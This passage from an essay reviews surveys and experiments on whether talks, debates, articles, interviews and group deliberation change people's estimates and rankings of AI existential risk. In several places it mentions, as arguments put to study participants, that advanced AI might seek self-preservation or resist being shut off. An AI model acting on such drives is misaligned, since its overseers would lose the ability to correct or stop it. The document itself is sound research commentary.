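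A teacher who posts on LessWrong as dvd noticed a similar gap. Nearly all of dvd's students would have been happy to pause AI, but none of them because of catastrophic risk. When they had to take the arguments seriously, students in separate discussions concluded that existential risk was probably a good thing. They reasoned that ordinary people had no other leverage over AI, and that fear for their own lives might make the industry's leaders stop before they destroyed everyone's jobs. This is one teacher's recollection, but it shows how a survey could mislead. If dvd had asked only whether governments should pause AI, the students would have seemed to be worried about extinction.

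| Course | Who answered | What the organisers measured | Same questions before and after? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anders's two classes, 2011 | His students | Expected size and badness of AGI's impact | Yes |
| *Preventing Human Extinction*, Stanford | A few students, to a reporter | Personal impressions | No |
| CS 2881, Harvard, 2025 | 44 of 65 officially, 21 of 69 for the staff | Satisfaction, effect on plans, remembered changes of view | No |
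| Seven-week course in Japan | 19 of 35 | Satisfaction and self-rated learning | No |
| BlueDot Impact, June 2024 | Course participants | Attendance, projects, ratings of the readings | No |

None of these organisers published how the same students ranked several dangers at both the start and end of a course. This is surprising, because they could collect those rankings by handing out a one-page form twice.

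### Members of a movement

The best data on changed priorities come from people who have been exposed to these arguments for years. In Rethink Charity's *EA Survey 2019 Series*, 42% of the 1,944 members of the effective altruism movement who answered the question said they had prioritised a different cause when they first became involved. Among those who named their earlier cause, 57% had started with global poverty and 11% with climate change. When respondents had to choose a single broad cause, 53% of those who had changed priorities chose the long-term future, a category that included catastrophic and existential risks.

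Members who switched causes mostly moved toward the long-term future. Of those who chose it, 55% had changed cause since joining, whereas 84% of those who chose global poverty had never changed. Members who described themselves as highly engaged were more likely to have switched, and they rated AI higher than other members did. In 2024, AI tied with global health and poverty for the highest rating, and the more engaged members still rated AI higher than the rest did.

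One explanation is that people in the movement hear good arguments about AI and change their minds. Another is that people who disagree get tired of hearing about AI and leave, which would raise AI's share of support among those who stay even if nobody changed their mind.

Departures can't explain everything, because 42% of the members who answered said they had changed priorities themselves. But departures could still distort the apparent direction of the changes. If 20 members moved from poverty to AI, 20 moved from AI to poverty, and half of the second group then left, a survey of the remaining members would show twice as many moving towards AI as away from it.

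Some evidence suggests that this kind of sorting happens. Disagreement about causes was the second most common reason given by members whose interest in the movement had declined over the previous year. But the link between engagement and long-term causes also appears among people who joined in the same year, so it isn't just a difference between earlier and later recruits. Engagement may change priorities, and people who already agree with the movement's leading organisations may also find it easier to become engaged. To separate the two effects, someone would have to follow new members for several years and keep surveying those who left.

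The survey is also a poor substitute for a pre/post survey because members had to remember what they had cared about when they joined, an average of 3.6 years earlier for those who had changed priorities. And the long-term category combined AI with pandemics, nuclear war and other dangers, so a move into it is weak evidence of how a person ranks those dangers against each other. Rethink Charity did find that AI was the most common single top priority among people who had switched from poverty or animal welfare, but well under half of them chose it.

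Career coaching from 80,000 Hours comes closer to a planned exposure. Members who had received it were 15 percentage points more likely to choose the long-term future (uncertainty range 7 to 23), after the analysts adjusted for differences such as gender and membership of other groups. Coaching may have persuaded some of them, but 80,000 Hours was already well known for recommending work on AI, and people who shared that view had more reason to ask for its advice. The statistical model explained only about 15% of the variation in members' choices, so it left out most of what determines which cause a person chooses.

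### The standard from meat ethics

Schwitzgebel, Cokelet and Singer's experiments on eating meat show what the risk courses lack. Earlier research gave little reason to expect the teaching in those experiments to work. Schwitzgebel had reviewed two laboratory studies of honesty and two studies of donations to student charities, and found no overall sign that ethics teaching changed behaviour. The research on attitudes was so flawed that he thought it hard to draw any conclusion from it.

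In the first experiment, students who studied meat ended up more critical of factory farming than those who studied charity, and they bought less meat on campus. Daily Nous' *Moral Philosophy Courses Can Change Students' Behavior* adds that the researchers found no evidence that students returned to old habits during the two months of purchases they could see. Anders's surveys could not have detected a lasting change or a change in behavior.

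The experiment doesn't show why the class worked. Schwitzgebel guessed that social influence had mattered more than the argument, according to Scientific American's *Ethics Lesson May Hold outside the Classroom*. A student who spends 50 minutes with a likeable vegetarian and a dozen classmates who are taking the question seriously may eat less meat for reasons that have little to do with the argument. Social influence could easily have the same effect in a seminar on AI.

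In the follow-up, Schwitzgebel and colleagues had students in three large classes read an argument for vegetarianism by the philosopher James Rachels and discuss it in small groups for 50 minutes. Half also watched an advocacy video with footage from factory farms. Afterwards the students had a worse opinion of factory farming, many pledged to eat less meat, and they bought less of it in the dining halls. The researchers detected no difference between the students who saw the footage and those who did not. Anders could have tested the effect of *Terminator 2* in a similar way, by showing it to only one of his two classes.

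A risk course would need a measure comparable to the dining card, and gifts of real money might work. A teacher could give each student $10 to divide among charities that work on AI, nuclear war and pandemics. Two months later, someone with no visible connection to the course could offer the same choice again. The first division would show how students rank the three risks, which opinions about a single risk do not, and the second would show whether that ranking had lasted.

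It would also need more students than these courses usually have. A common formula gives the number required in each group to detect a difference between two percentages, p₁ and p₂:

n per group ≈ 7.84 × [p₁(1 − p₁) + p₂(1 − p₂)] / (p₁ − p₂)²

The 7.84 reflects the conventional choice of a 5% chance of a false alarm if the teaching does nothing and an 80% chance of detecting the difference if it is real. In the meat experiment, 29% of the charity group and 43% of the meat group called eating factory-farmed meat unethical. Detecting a difference of that size takes about 180 students per group, or 360 in all. If Harvard had split its class of 70 in half, it could have reliably detected only a huge effect, such as 29% of one half putting AI first and 61% of the other. To detect an effect as large as the one on meat, it would have to repeat the course five or six times. Even that may be too few,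 because students in the same discussion group influence one another, and in the meat experiment agreement varied widely from one teaching assistant's students to another's.

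## What do a single talk, debate, interview or reading change?

The news can change students' minds during a course that lasts months. A talk lasts about an hour, so if the audience answers the same question just before and after it, any shift almost certainly comes from something that happened in the room. Kestin and Soares (2026) surveyed a Harvard audience this way on 11 March 2026 for *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event*.

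### An hour at Harvard

Nate Soares, president of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute and co-author of the book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, summarised the case for about 13 minutes. Greg Kestin, who teaches physics at Harvard, then questioned him for about 35 minutes, using counterarguments collected from colleagues and from people who work on AI safety. One was that language models learn from human data, so they may understand what people want better than earlier kinds of AI. The audience asked questions for the last 13 minutes.

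Both surveys asked for the probability that future AI would cause human extinction or "similarly permanent and severe disempowerment", assuming that the companies building it went ahead largely unimpeded. People chose one of seven ranges, such as 40–60%, and Kestin and Soares counted each answer as the midpoint of its range. Among the 89 people whose two answers they could match, the mean rose from 50.5% to 56.9%. Twenty-nine people moved to a higher range, six moved to a lower one and 54 stayed in the same range. The median rose much more than the mean, from 50% to 70%, but with ranges this wide it can only move in large steps.

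These people were already worried when they arrived. AI researchers who answered a similar question in 2023 gave a median of 5% and a mean of 16.2%, though their question did not ask them to assume that nobody would hinder the companies.

People who said they had known little about the subject moved the most:

| Familiarity before the talk | People | Moved up | Stayed | Moved down | Average shift (points) |
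|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A little | 15 | 60% | 40% | 0% | +12 |
| A moderate amount | 31 | 39% | 52% | 10% | +10 |
| A great deal | 32 | 22% | 75% | 3% | +3 |
| Expert level | 10 | 0% | 80% | 20% | −4 |

The 89th person had heard nothing about it before. The fall among the experts comes from just two people.

In the surveys, respondents also said whether reducing the risk of extinction from AI should be a global priority alongside pandemics and nuclear war. Agreement rose from 93% to 96%, and strong agreement from 73% to 85%. These answers don't show how people rank the three risks, since someone can agree and still rank AI last.

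Kestin and Soares calculated that their data were 3,734 times as likely if people tended to move up as if they were equally likely to move either way. The calculation uses only the 35 people who moved. It compares a model in which each of them had a 29-in-35 chance of going up, the proportion that actually did, with a model in which the chance was one half:

(29/35)²⁹ × (6/35)⁶ ÷ (1/2)³⁵ ≈ 3,700

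The ratio slightly overstates the case against luck, because the figure of 29 in 35 comes from the same data. Luck is still a poor explanation, and so is regression to the mean, because nobody had picked these people for their low first answers. But the ratio doesn't show why people changed their answers. Soares's arguments, his manner and a demand effect could each have produced 29 rises and 6 falls. A demand effect was a real risk because the speaker and the moderator ran the survey themselves, although the answers were anonymous.

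Missing responses may also have skewed the result. Of the roughly 180 people who attended, 40 took only the first survey and 24 took only the second. If the 40 left because the talk annoyed them, the average rise is too high, but they are unlikely to account for all of it. Including them would cut the rise from 6.4 points to about 4.4 if none of them had changed their minds. To eliminate the rise, they would have had to lower their estimates by an average of 14 points.

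The pattern by familiarity is harder to trust, because people rated their familiarity only after the talk. Someone who had read a few articles about AI risk might be shaken by the talk, realise how little she knew and tick "a little", while someone who had read just as much might hear nothing that moved him, conclude that he already knew it all and tick "a great deal". Answers like these would produce the pattern in the table even if prior knowledge made no difference. Kestin and Soares could have avoided this problem by asking about familiarity in the first survey.

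If the ratings were accurate, the pattern could be explained by newcomers having more to learn, but that would not by itself explain why Kestin and Soares found no significant link between familiarity and the first answer. If hearing these arguments raises a newcomer's estimate by 12 points, people who had heard them before should have arrived with higher estimates. The effect of the arguments may fade, people familiar with them may also have heard good objections, or newcomers may come to a talk with this title only if they are already unusually worried. The survey can't separate these possibilities.

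Average confidence in the estimates rose from 2.72 to 3.02 on a five-point scale, and those whose estimates rose tended to gain more confidence. Kestin and Soares take this as a sign that people were updating their beliefs, but we would expect the same result if a fluent speaker had just persuaded them. A knowledge quiz would have been better evidence, because learning more about a hard question can also leave a person less sure of the answer.

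### When the other side speaks too

Kestin raised objections, but Soares had no opponent on stage. At the Munk Debate in Toronto on 22 June 2023, Yoshua Bengio, a pioneer of modern AI, and the physicist Max Tegmark argued for the motion that AI research and development poses an existential threat. Yann LeCun, then Meta's chief AI scientist, and the computer scientist Melanie Mitchell argued against it.

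Von Wendt (2023), in *Did Bengio and Tegmark lose a debate about AI x-risk*, summarizes the arguments from the perspective of the worried side. Tegmark put the probability of an existential catastrophe above 10%. LeCun compared the risk to an asteroid wiping out humanity. He accepted that AI would one day surpass people but thought engineers would keep it docile, because nobody would be foolish enough to build unsafe AI. Mitchell thought AI would remain below human level for a long time and that talk of extinction distracted from harms already happening.

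Before Munk Debates' *Artificial Intelligence Debate* (2023), 67% of the audience supported the motion and 33% opposed it, and 92% said the debate might change their minds. The voting system then broke down, so the organisers collected the final votes by email. They first announced a result of 61% to 39%, then corrected it to 64% to 36%. LeCun and Mitchell, who opposed the motion, won on a swing of three points.

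A three-point swing is weak evidence that the debate changed minds. Von Wendt could not find out how many people had answered the email. If the two votes were random samples of the audience, each would have needed about 1,900 voters for a swing of this size to be statistically significant. The email vote may also have drawn a different mix of people. If nobody had changed their mind, but half of the motion's opponents and only 44% of its supporters had replied, the result would still have been 64% to 36%. A show of hands near the end looked almost tied among the people visible behind the stage, which suggests a larger swing, but they were only a small part of the audience.

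Six days after the event, Munk Debates (2023) reported that only 3% of the audience had changed their opinions, but 3% was the net change between the two votes. People who switched in opposite directions cancel each other out, so if the same people voted both times, anywhere from 3% to 69% of them could have changed sides.

A yes-or-no vote also misses changes of opinion that don't switch a person's answer. The motion did not specify how probable a catastrophe must be to count as a threat. Someone who thought a 5% chance was enough could have estimated 40% before the debate and 10% after it, and voted yes both times. The Harvard survey would have recorded a large fall.

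One of von Wendt's readers agreed with LeCun and Mitchell but moved towards Bengio, mainly because LeCun and Mitchell had made only points the reader already knew. Someone who learns from a debate should respond this way, since even an excellent argument can fail to move anyone who has heard it before.

The talk and the debate had different speakers, audiences, questions and dates, so comparing them gives only weak evidence that a debate cancels out the effect of a talk. A set of polls by AI Impacts, a research group that studies the future of AI, comes closer to a fair test because the arguments stayed the same.

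### Which arguments move people

AI Impacts' *What happens if you present 500 people with an argument* describes four casual polls of about 570 Americans. Each person estimated the probability that very advanced AI would cause humanity to go extinct or lose most of its power. They then read one argument, rated how compelling it was and gave the estimate again. In the first poll, every argument came with a list of counterarguments. Of the 40 people who answered, 21 lowered their estimates, 7 raised them and 12 kept them the same. The second and fourth polls left out the counterarguments, and estimates rose overall.

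AI Impacts' *Ten arguments that AI is an existential risk* sets out the arguments in full. The one it calls "competent non-aligned agents" is roughly that people will build AI systems that pursue goals on their own, that they won't work out how to make those goals compatible with human welfare, and that the systems will be capable enough to gain the power they need, so AI will control most of the future and steer it against human interests. Readers who also see the counterarguments are immediately shown possible weak steps, which they would otherwise have to find themselves.

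A commenter suggested adding a reply to each counterargument, but AI Impacts did not run this version. If the replies made estimates rise again, that would suggest that people mostly follow whoever spoke last, a question for laboratory work on speaking order. If estimates ended up near where they began, the mere presence of an objection might explain the fall. AI Impacts also did not randomly assign people to arguments with or without counterarguments, so differences between the groups could also have contributed.

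In the main poll, about 500 people saw no counterarguments, and their estimates rose slightly, by about 1.3 points on average. Twenty per cent raised their estimate, 15% lowered it and 65% gave the same answer. If each person who changed their answer had been equally likely to raise or lower it, a gap at least this wide would have occurred about 6% of the time. The average estimate was 24%, far below that of the Harvard audience, and these people were paid to read a few lines on a screen rather than spending an evening with an author.

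The pollsters also included a decoy. They introduced it as an argument that AI might threaten humanity, but its only claim was that AI might contribute substantially to the production of music. People rated it the third most compelling of the eleven arguments. More reassuringly, it ranked third from the bottom at raising their estimates. Still, the rating shows that a reader's opinion of an argument is a poor guide to its relevance.

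The arguments that raised estimates most were about ordinary human processes getting out of hand, including the speed of change and catastrophic tools. Arguments about AI as a new and more capable species came next. An appeal to expert opinion, which campaigners often use, did worst. A commenter noticed that it gave 5% as an example of what experts believe, so someone who started at the median estimate of 11% and deferred to the experts would have lowered theirs. The argument may therefore have persuaded people and still lowered their estimates. With only about 45 people per argument, the exact order is unreliable.

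*What AI Safety Materials Do ML Researchers Find Compelling?* (2022) describes a pilot study in which about 28 machine-learning researchers read or watched eight introductions to AI safety. They preferred technical pieces by others in their field and disliked philosophical approaches and an emphasis on fear. Carlsmith's talk on power-seeking AI, which people in effective altruism tend to admire, came last. The researchers rated how much they liked each piece, how far they agreed with it and how informative they found it, but not whether it had changed their view of the risk. A commenter pointed out that the favourites also put less emphasis on extinction, so a campaigner who chose the most popular materials might convey less of the danger. Everyone took the materials in the same order, which could have influenced the ratings.

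### Does an article change the ranking?

None of these studies had people rank AI against other dangers. Alexia Georgiadis of the Existential Risk Observatory, which campaigns to raise public awareness of such risks, ran one that did (Otto 2023, *Paper Summary*). She showed 500 Americans and Dutch people one news article or video each about the danger from AI. Before and after, they listed and ranked three events that could cause human extinction within a century. AI entered the list or rose on it for 40% of them on average, and for between 26% and 64% depending on the article or video. Their average estimate of the probability that AI would cause extinction rose from 13.5% to 20.3%.

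This rise of 6.8 percentage points is almost the same as the 6.4-point rise at Harvard. It is nearly twice as large in log-odds (0.49 against 0.26, calculated from the group averages) because these people started much lower.

The 40% figure may overstate the effect, because Georgiadis counted every rise as a success and every fall as no effect. If people had filled in their lists carelessly, so that AI went up for a fifth of them and down for another fifth, she would have recorded heightened awareness in 20% without any real change. The average probability does not have this flaw, since falls pull it down. But she had no control group, and people who have just watched a video about AI ending the world will easily think of AI when they are next asked for causes of extinction.

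In April 2023, the Existential Risk Observatory repeated the exercise with 350 Americans and seven new items. AI rose on the lists of about 30% to 52% of each group, and people's concern increased by 0.7 to 1.5 points on a scale from 0 to 10. Before reading anything, 12.3% put AI on their first list, compared with 6.9% in December 2022. Several months of heavy news coverage of ChatGPT had raised the share by about five points, while a single article moved AI up the list for about a third of its readers or more within minutes. Perhaps much of an article's effect wears off quickly, or few people outside a survey read such an article to the end.

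In *Does Anthropomorphic Language Impact Public Perceptions of AI?*, Hou, Hao and colleagues (2026) randomly assigned Americans recruited online to read one of five sets of articles. Four sets explained AI neutrally, and whether they described the systems as if they were human made little or no difference. The fifth contained warnings about catastrophic risks. The 97 people who read it had a worse opinion of AI's effect on society afterwards, and less faith in safety testing. The data on AI's effect on society were about 147,000 times as probable if opinions had changed on average as if they had not, which is very strong evidence of a change.

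But the result on loss of human control, which is central to the argument for extinction, was inconclusive. The warnings may have made people feel more negative about AI in general without convincing them of the specific argument. The way control was measured could also explain the result, because Hou and colleagues used different statements about control before and after the reading, but kept the same question about AI's effect on society. They also tested the effect of the warnings only by comparing readers' answers before and after, although they had four other groups available for comparison.

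People can apparently become more worried about one danger without becoming less worried about another. Critics often fear that warnings about extinction push more immediate harms down people's lists. Hoes and Gilardi (2025), in *Existential risk narratives about AI do not distract from its immediate harms*, tested this in three experiments with 10,800 people, who saw headlines that presented AI as a catastrophic risk, described its immediate effects on society or praised its benefits. Respondents were much more concerned about immediate risks than existential ones. According to the University of Zurich, they remained aware of present threats even after seeing apocalyptic warnings.

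A message can raise people's estimate of a risk without moving them to act on it. *From Catastrophic to Concrete* (2025) tested messages on 1,063 people. Messages about jobs and children had the most potential to mobilise them, while messages about existential risk ranked last in every demographic group.

### Why experts did not move

Most members of the public have given the subject little thought, which may be why an article can change their views. Field (2025), in *Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?*, tested whether reading a short text would also change the views of people who work on AI. He emailed 1,090 of them, most of whom had published papers at NeurIPS, a leading machine-learning conference, and 111 took part. They rated nine statements, such as "AGI is too far away to be worth worrying about" and "Catastrophic risks from advanced AI are generally overstated",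 on a five-point scale. Each then read one of four texts, chosen at random, and rated the statements again.

Three of the four texts were warnings. Stuart Russell, who co-wrote the standard AI textbook, summarised the alignment problem. The computer scientist Bill Joy wrote about dangerous technologies in general, and Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher, described a vivid near-future scenario. The fourth, a *Wired* article about preventing the misuse of AI, mentioned neither AGI nor extinction and served as the baseline.

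Afterwards, the experts were slightly more concerned, but Field could not rule out chance, and the four texts had similar effects. He suggests that the experts hold firm and coherent worldviews and may be defensive about them. The experiment may also have been too small to detect an effect. Only 87 people got past the reading, or about 22 per text. If individual changes had a standard deviation of 0.8 points, a comparison of two texts would have had a good chance of detecting only a difference of about two-thirds of a point or more. That would be a large effect for a text that took less than five minutes to read. It is two-fifths of the gap between academics, who averaged 3.27 on the statement that catastrophic risks are overstated, and safety researchers, who averaged 1.57.

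Some experts had specific objections to what they read. One complained that the text extrapolated naively from a graph, and that by the same logic transistors would one day be smaller than the laws of physics allow. Someone who already has an answer to an argument has little reason to change their mind, whether or not the answer is good.

Field also asked the experts how well they knew terms such as "instrumental convergence", the idea that AI systems with very different goals would all seek some of the same things, such as staying switched on. Sixty-three per cent had never heard of instrumental convergence or had only heard the name. Those who knew it better were less likely to think that catastrophic risks are overstated. Of those familiar with "scalable oversight", which means supervising AI systems that are more capable than their supervisors, 15% agreed that people can always turn off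 an AI that behaves badly, compared with 41% of the rest. Field suggests that scepticism may come more from unfamiliarity with the research than from disagreement with it. If so, a good course would make sceptics more concerned.

The correlation between familiarity with AI risk and concern about it doesn't show that familiarity causes concern, because concern can also lead to familiarity. People who fear that AI will escape control have more reason to read about it than people who find the idea silly. Teaching skeptics about the risk may therefore persuade few of them.

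The way Field found his participants adds to the problem. About 9% were safety researchers, most of whom he had recruited through a fellowship on AI safety. They knew the terms and were far more worried than everyone else, so this small group could have produced much of the correlation. Their average on the statement that catastrophic risks are overstated was about 1.7 points lower than that of the other participants, and the standard deviation of all the answers was about 1.2. Suppose that they also rated their knowledge of instrumental convergence 2.3 points higher on Field's scale from 0 to 4, and that those ratings had a standard deviation of 1.3. The correlation that comes purely from the difference between the two groups is then

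0.09 × 0.91 × 2.3 × (−1.7) / (1.3 × 1.2) ≈ −0.21

Field found −0.23. The 2.3 and the 1.3 are guesses, but they show that familiarity might have made almost no difference among the academics and engineers, the people a course would try to reach.

People can also be familiar with an idea without knowing the term for it. Most of the experts did not know the phrase "instrumental convergence", but 51% agreed that drives for self-preservation and control would emerge in sufficiently advanced AI. At Harvard, where people chose to attend a talk about extinction, those who knew more about the arguments were no more worried beforehand than those who knew less. Since the link between knowledge and worry appears in one self-selected group but not in another, it probably depends a good deal on who ends up in each group.

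Field assigned texts at random, which is a better test of what teaching does than correlations are, and found no clear effect. A larger experiment with several hours of reading would be more informative than further correlational studies.

### Interviews, and an email months later

Vael Gates spent much longer with each expert than Field did, interviewing 97 AI researchers for 40 to 60 minutes each in February and March 2022. Gates chose 92 of them from submissions to NeurIPS and ICML, another leading machine-learning conference, and found the other five through informal recommendations. The *AI Risk Discussions* website has 83 of the transcripts, which include the researchers' objections.

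Gates put two arguments to the researchers. The first was that highly intelligent systems will fail to pursue exactly what their designers intended, and that this is dangerous. The second was that such systems will have an incentive to prevent people from shutting them off or limiting them. The researchers were fairly evenly split on both. Critics of the first argument expected engineers to solve the problem in the normal course of development, or to catch faults in testing. Some pointed out that humans have conflicting goals too, and have survived so far. Critics of the second thought that designers would not create such incentives, or that people or other AI systems would supervise the machines. Eleven researchers raised the idea that AGI was less dangerous than other large-scale risks. These interviews took place before ChatGPT's release, when many researchers had never needed an opinion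 on the matter.

Some researchers showed signs of changing their views during the conversations. Thirty people said at some point that AGI would never arrive, and nine of them also gave an estimate of when it might. When Gates asked 58 of the researchers whether they had changed their minds about anything, 24 said yes. That share is probably too high, because Gates tended not to ask people who seemed frustrated or unlikely to have changed their minds.

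Five to six months later, Gates emailed 86 of the researchers, and 82 (95%) replied. 51% said the interview had had a lasting effect on their beliefs. If that means 42 of the 82, and everyone else is counted as a no, the share of all 97 is still 43%. Dropout is therefore a much smaller problem here than in most of the course surveys.

It is less clear what a "yes" means. Like the Harvard students' answers about their plans, it does not show the direction of the change, and the question did not ask which belief had changed or by how much. Someone who had only learned what alignment meant could truthfully say yes, and there were probably many such people, since only 41% had heard of it before. A "no" is also ambiguous, because someone whose views shifted gradually may not remember what started the change, or may think they always held their present view.

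Politeness could also have inflated the figure, because the researchers were answering someone who had spent up to an hour with them and plainly cared about the subject. Those who had said during the interview that they had changed their minds were much more likely to report a lasting effect (a correlation of 0.49). That may mean the changes lasted, but agreeable people would also tend to say yes both times.

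The replies can't measure a change in beliefs because there is no probability or ranking from before the interview to compare them with. But half a year later, about half of those who replied said the interview had mattered, whether or not they really remembered it that way, and few people would say that of a five-minute reading.

Gates also asked the researchers whether the interview had led them to do anything new at work, and 15% said yes. People are less likely to say this just to be polite, because an action is specific and a follow-up question could expose a false answer. Neither the researchers' opinion of the two arguments nor their AGI forecasts predicted who would report an effect. None of those who had taken a new action had told Gates during the interview that they were interested in working on alignment.

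## What happens when a group must rank many risks together?

Government agencies have one budget for many dangers, so they need to rank them all together. Gates and Field did not ask researchers to rank AI against other dangers, but others have developed ways for a group to rank ten or twenty dangers at once. Although most of these dangers are far smaller than human extinction, the exercises show how people's rankings of a whole list change when they discuss the dangers with each other.

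### The dangers at a fictitious school

A group at Carnegie Mellon University developed the best-tested method for ranking risks as a group after the White House's Office of Science and Technology Policy asked for a way to set risk priorities. To try it out, Florig, Morgan and colleagues invented a middle school with 22 risks to its students' health and safety, including school bus accidents, food poisoning, lightning and plane crashes (*A Deliberative Method for Ranking Risks (I)*, 2001). Fischhoff and Willis explain the method's steps and the reasons for them in *Adolescent Vulnerability*.

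Experts begin by defining the risks. At the school, they separated falls, sports injuries, bus accidents and car accidents, because different authorities would deal with each. Experts then choose the attributes that people will use to compare the risks. Earlier studies had found that people's ratings of hazards mostly reflect three things: how well people and scientists understand the hazard, how much dread it causes, and how many people it harms. The team picked 11 attributes to represent all three, including deaths per year, the most deaths in a single episode, and how far students and parents can control their exposure. They left out features such as threats to national security, which would be nearly the same for every risk at a school and so could not affect the ranking.

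Next, the experts write a summary sheet for each risk in a standard format. According to the sheet on buses, half of the school's 430 students ride them, and the route uses an expressway and crosses a railway line, which makes a catastrophic crash four to six times as likely as the national average. The sheets give low, high and best estimates. They express the risk of death both as a number of deaths per year and as a student's chance in a million, to limit framing effects.

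Participants read the sheets and rank the risks on their own. They also rate how much each attribute matters to them, and the moderators work out the ranking those ratings imply, most simply with a weighted sum. Suppose risks are scored from 0 to 10 for expected deaths and for how poorly scientists understand them. A natural pandemic scores 8 and 2, and AI scores 5 and 10. If a participant gives deaths 80% of the weight, the pandemic's total is 0.8 × 8 + 0.2 × 2, or 6.8, and AI's is 6.0. With equal weights, the totals are 5.0 and 7.5, so AI comes first. If a participant ranked AI first but her weights put the pandemic first, the moderators encourage her to work out why. She may have misread a sheet, or she may care about something that is not among the attributes.

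The group meets only after this to discuss the risks and try to agree on a ranking. Afterwards everyone ranks the risks again in private, so a person who kept quiet or gave way in the discussion can still disagree.

Throughout, the moderators ask people to ignore how cheap or easy a risk would be to reduce. Fischhoff and Willis argue that a society may sensibly neglect a large risk if nothing can be done about it, but that people should still know it is large, in case too little is going into finding solutions. The group therefore ranks risks by how much they concern its members. Setting priorities would also require knowing how easily each risk could be reduced and how much is already spent on it.

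### Does agreement mean learning?

In *A Deliberative Method for Ranking Risks (II)*, Morgan, DeKay and colleagues (2001) tested the method on 218 risk managers. The managers' direct rankings were reasonably close to those implied by the weights they gave to the risks' attributes. Managers who disagreed about which attributes mattered most still produced similar rankings. This could happen if the risks that were worst on one attribute tended to be bad on others too.

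Other researchers repeated the exercise with members of the public. Willis, DeKay and colleagues (2004), in *Ecological Risk Ranking*, had 23 people rank ten hazards in a fictional Midwestern county. *Evaluating an analytic-deliberative method for ranking environmental risks* (2010) describes a test in China with five groups of eight or nine people. In 2012, Russell Lundberg and Henry Willis ran three workshops, with 26 people in all, on threats to the United States. The table gives the average correlation between two participants' rankings, where 1 means everyone ranked the risks in the same order.

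| Exercise | First individual rankings | Final individual rankings |
|---|---|---|
| Morgan and colleagues, school | 0.59 | 0.86 |
| Willis and colleagues, county | 0.39 | 0.87 |
| China, environmental hazards | 0.29 | 0.70 |
| US threats, first workshop | 0.29 | 0.77 |
| US threats, second workshop | 0.44 | 0.54 |
| US threats, third workshop | 0.15 | 0.54 |

Agreement rose every time, although the rise in the second US workshop was small enough to be chance. Many people must have changed their lists considerably, because the first rankings in the third workshop barely agreed, with a correlation of 0.15.

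A statistical model of the US workshops predicts a person's final rank for a hazard by adding 0.36 times her first rank to 0.66 times the group's rank. If she first ranked oil spills eighth and her group ranked them fourth, the model predicts a final rank of about 5.5, which is about three-fifths of the way to the group's position. In the county exercise, where the group's ranking had a weight of 0.84, she would have moved more than four-fifths of the way.

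Willis and colleagues suggest that the materials and discussions may have corrected misconceptions and helped people clarify their values. But people who gave in to the group would produce the same numbers, so Lundberg and Willis looked for signs of conformity. Their participants rated the encouragement of different opinions at 5.2 on a scale from 0 to 6, and reported learning more at each stage of the workshop than they had known beforehand. Their final rankings also followed the hazards' consequences, such as deaths and economic damage, at least as closely as their first rankings had. This is some evidence of learning, although people who conform often don't notice it, and a group that conformed to its best-informed member would also move closer to the facts.

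A control group could settle much of this by reading the sheets, weighing the attributes and ranking the hazards twice without ever meeting. If its members' lists converged as much as the other groups' lists did, the discussion could not be the main cause. Collecting a ranking before anyone reads a sheet would also help. In these exercises, the first ranking comes after the reading, so the table leaves out any changes the sheets caused. A course that first surveyed its students after the lectures would likewise miss any changes the lectures caused.

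The sheets describing the risks may strongly affect how people rank them. In *Risk Ranking*, Webster, Jardine and colleagues (2008) had 29 members of the public and 21 experts rank six food risks, such as salmonella and mad cow disease, using a modified version of the method. They concluded that the framing of the attributes seemed to influence people's choices most.

### Hurricanes above terrorists

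Lundberg and Willis recruited participants in Pittsburgh and Santa Monica, mostly through online adverts, and paid them $100 for five or six hours' work. The participants' sheets described ten hazards by 17 attributes, including psychological harm, environmental damage and disruption to government. Participants reported considering most of these attributes, but cared most about the greatest number of deaths in a single event, the average number of deaths per year and the number of severe injuries.

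| Hazard | Final order | Order by expected deaths | Three groups' rankings |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pandemic influenza | 1 | 1 | 1, 2, 1 |
| Hurricanes | 2 | 4= | 4, 3, 2 |
| Earthquakes | 3 | 3 | 2, 4, 3 |
| Tornadoes | 4 | 4= | 6, 6, 4 |
| Nuclear attack by terrorists | 5 | 2 | 3, 1, 6 |
| Bombing by terrorists | 6 | 7 | 7, 5, 5 |
| Toxic chemical release | 7 | 8 | 5, 7, 8 |
| Oil spill | 8 | 9 | 8, 8, 7 |
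| Anthrax attack | 9 | 6 | 9, 10, 9 |
| Cyber-attack | 10 | 10 | 10, 9, 10 |

The 26 volunteers ranked natural disasters in the first four places. By contrast, four of the six main drivers of risk in the US Department of Homeland Security's strategic review at the time related to terrorism, and one to natural disasters. A group this small can't represent the country, but its ranking casts doubt on the idea that the public will always demand protection from terrorists first.

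The news seems to have had little influence. Hurricane Sandy struck between the first and second workshops, and the later groups were not significantly more worried about hurricanes. People in Santa Monica, where earthquakes are a real threat, did not rank them significantly higher than people in Pittsburgh did. But there were so few participants that only a very large effect would have been visible.

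In *Examining the Effectiveness of Risk Elicitations* (2019), Lundberg and Willis later compared the workshop rankings with those from a nationally representative survey that asked for quick judgements. They found the workshop rankings more informed and less biased. But the two groups also contained different kinds of people, and those willing to spend most of a day ranking hazards may have been more careful to begin with.

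One workshop group ranked nuclear terrorism first and another ranked it sixth, and individual rankings were spread across the whole list with no clear peak. The participants mostly disagreed about how likely it was. Some argued that only a state had ever used nuclear weapons, and only in war. Others replied that weapons keep advancing, so in the long run somebody would use one. Participants could not settle the argument using the sheets, because the lowest and highest estimates were further apart for a nuclear detonation than for any other hazard.

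Morgan and colleagues had already found less agreement about risks with high variance. That is discouraging for ranking catastrophic risks this way, since they combine enormous harm with very uncertain probabilities. A summary sheet on AI would have to include a best estimate of deaths per year. The superforecasters' 0.38% chance of extinction from AI, applied to eight billion people and spread over the 78 years from 2022 to 2100, comes to about 390,000 expected deaths a year. An author who put the chance at 10% would write about 10 million. For readers who cared mostly about deaths, AI's rank would then depend on the author's estimate.

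The Department of Homeland Security later adapted the method to cross-border threats such as terrorism, drug smuggling and invasive species. *Augmenting the Deliberative Method for Ranking Risks* raises the further problem that a ranked list does not show how large each risk is. The first risk may be slightly worse than the second or a hundred times worse, and a funder would want to know which.

Better information might also leave many priorities unchanged. Friedman (2014) argues that Americans' priorities on terrorism, climate change and violent crime come mainly from their views about which victims deserve more protection and where the government should intervene, and less from misjudging how large the dangers are. The workshops are a weak test of his argument, because the facilitators asked people how concerned they were about each hazard, not what the government should do. Two people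 could agree that pandemics are the greatest danger and still disagree about whether to spend tax money on them.

### Economists and students in Copenhagen

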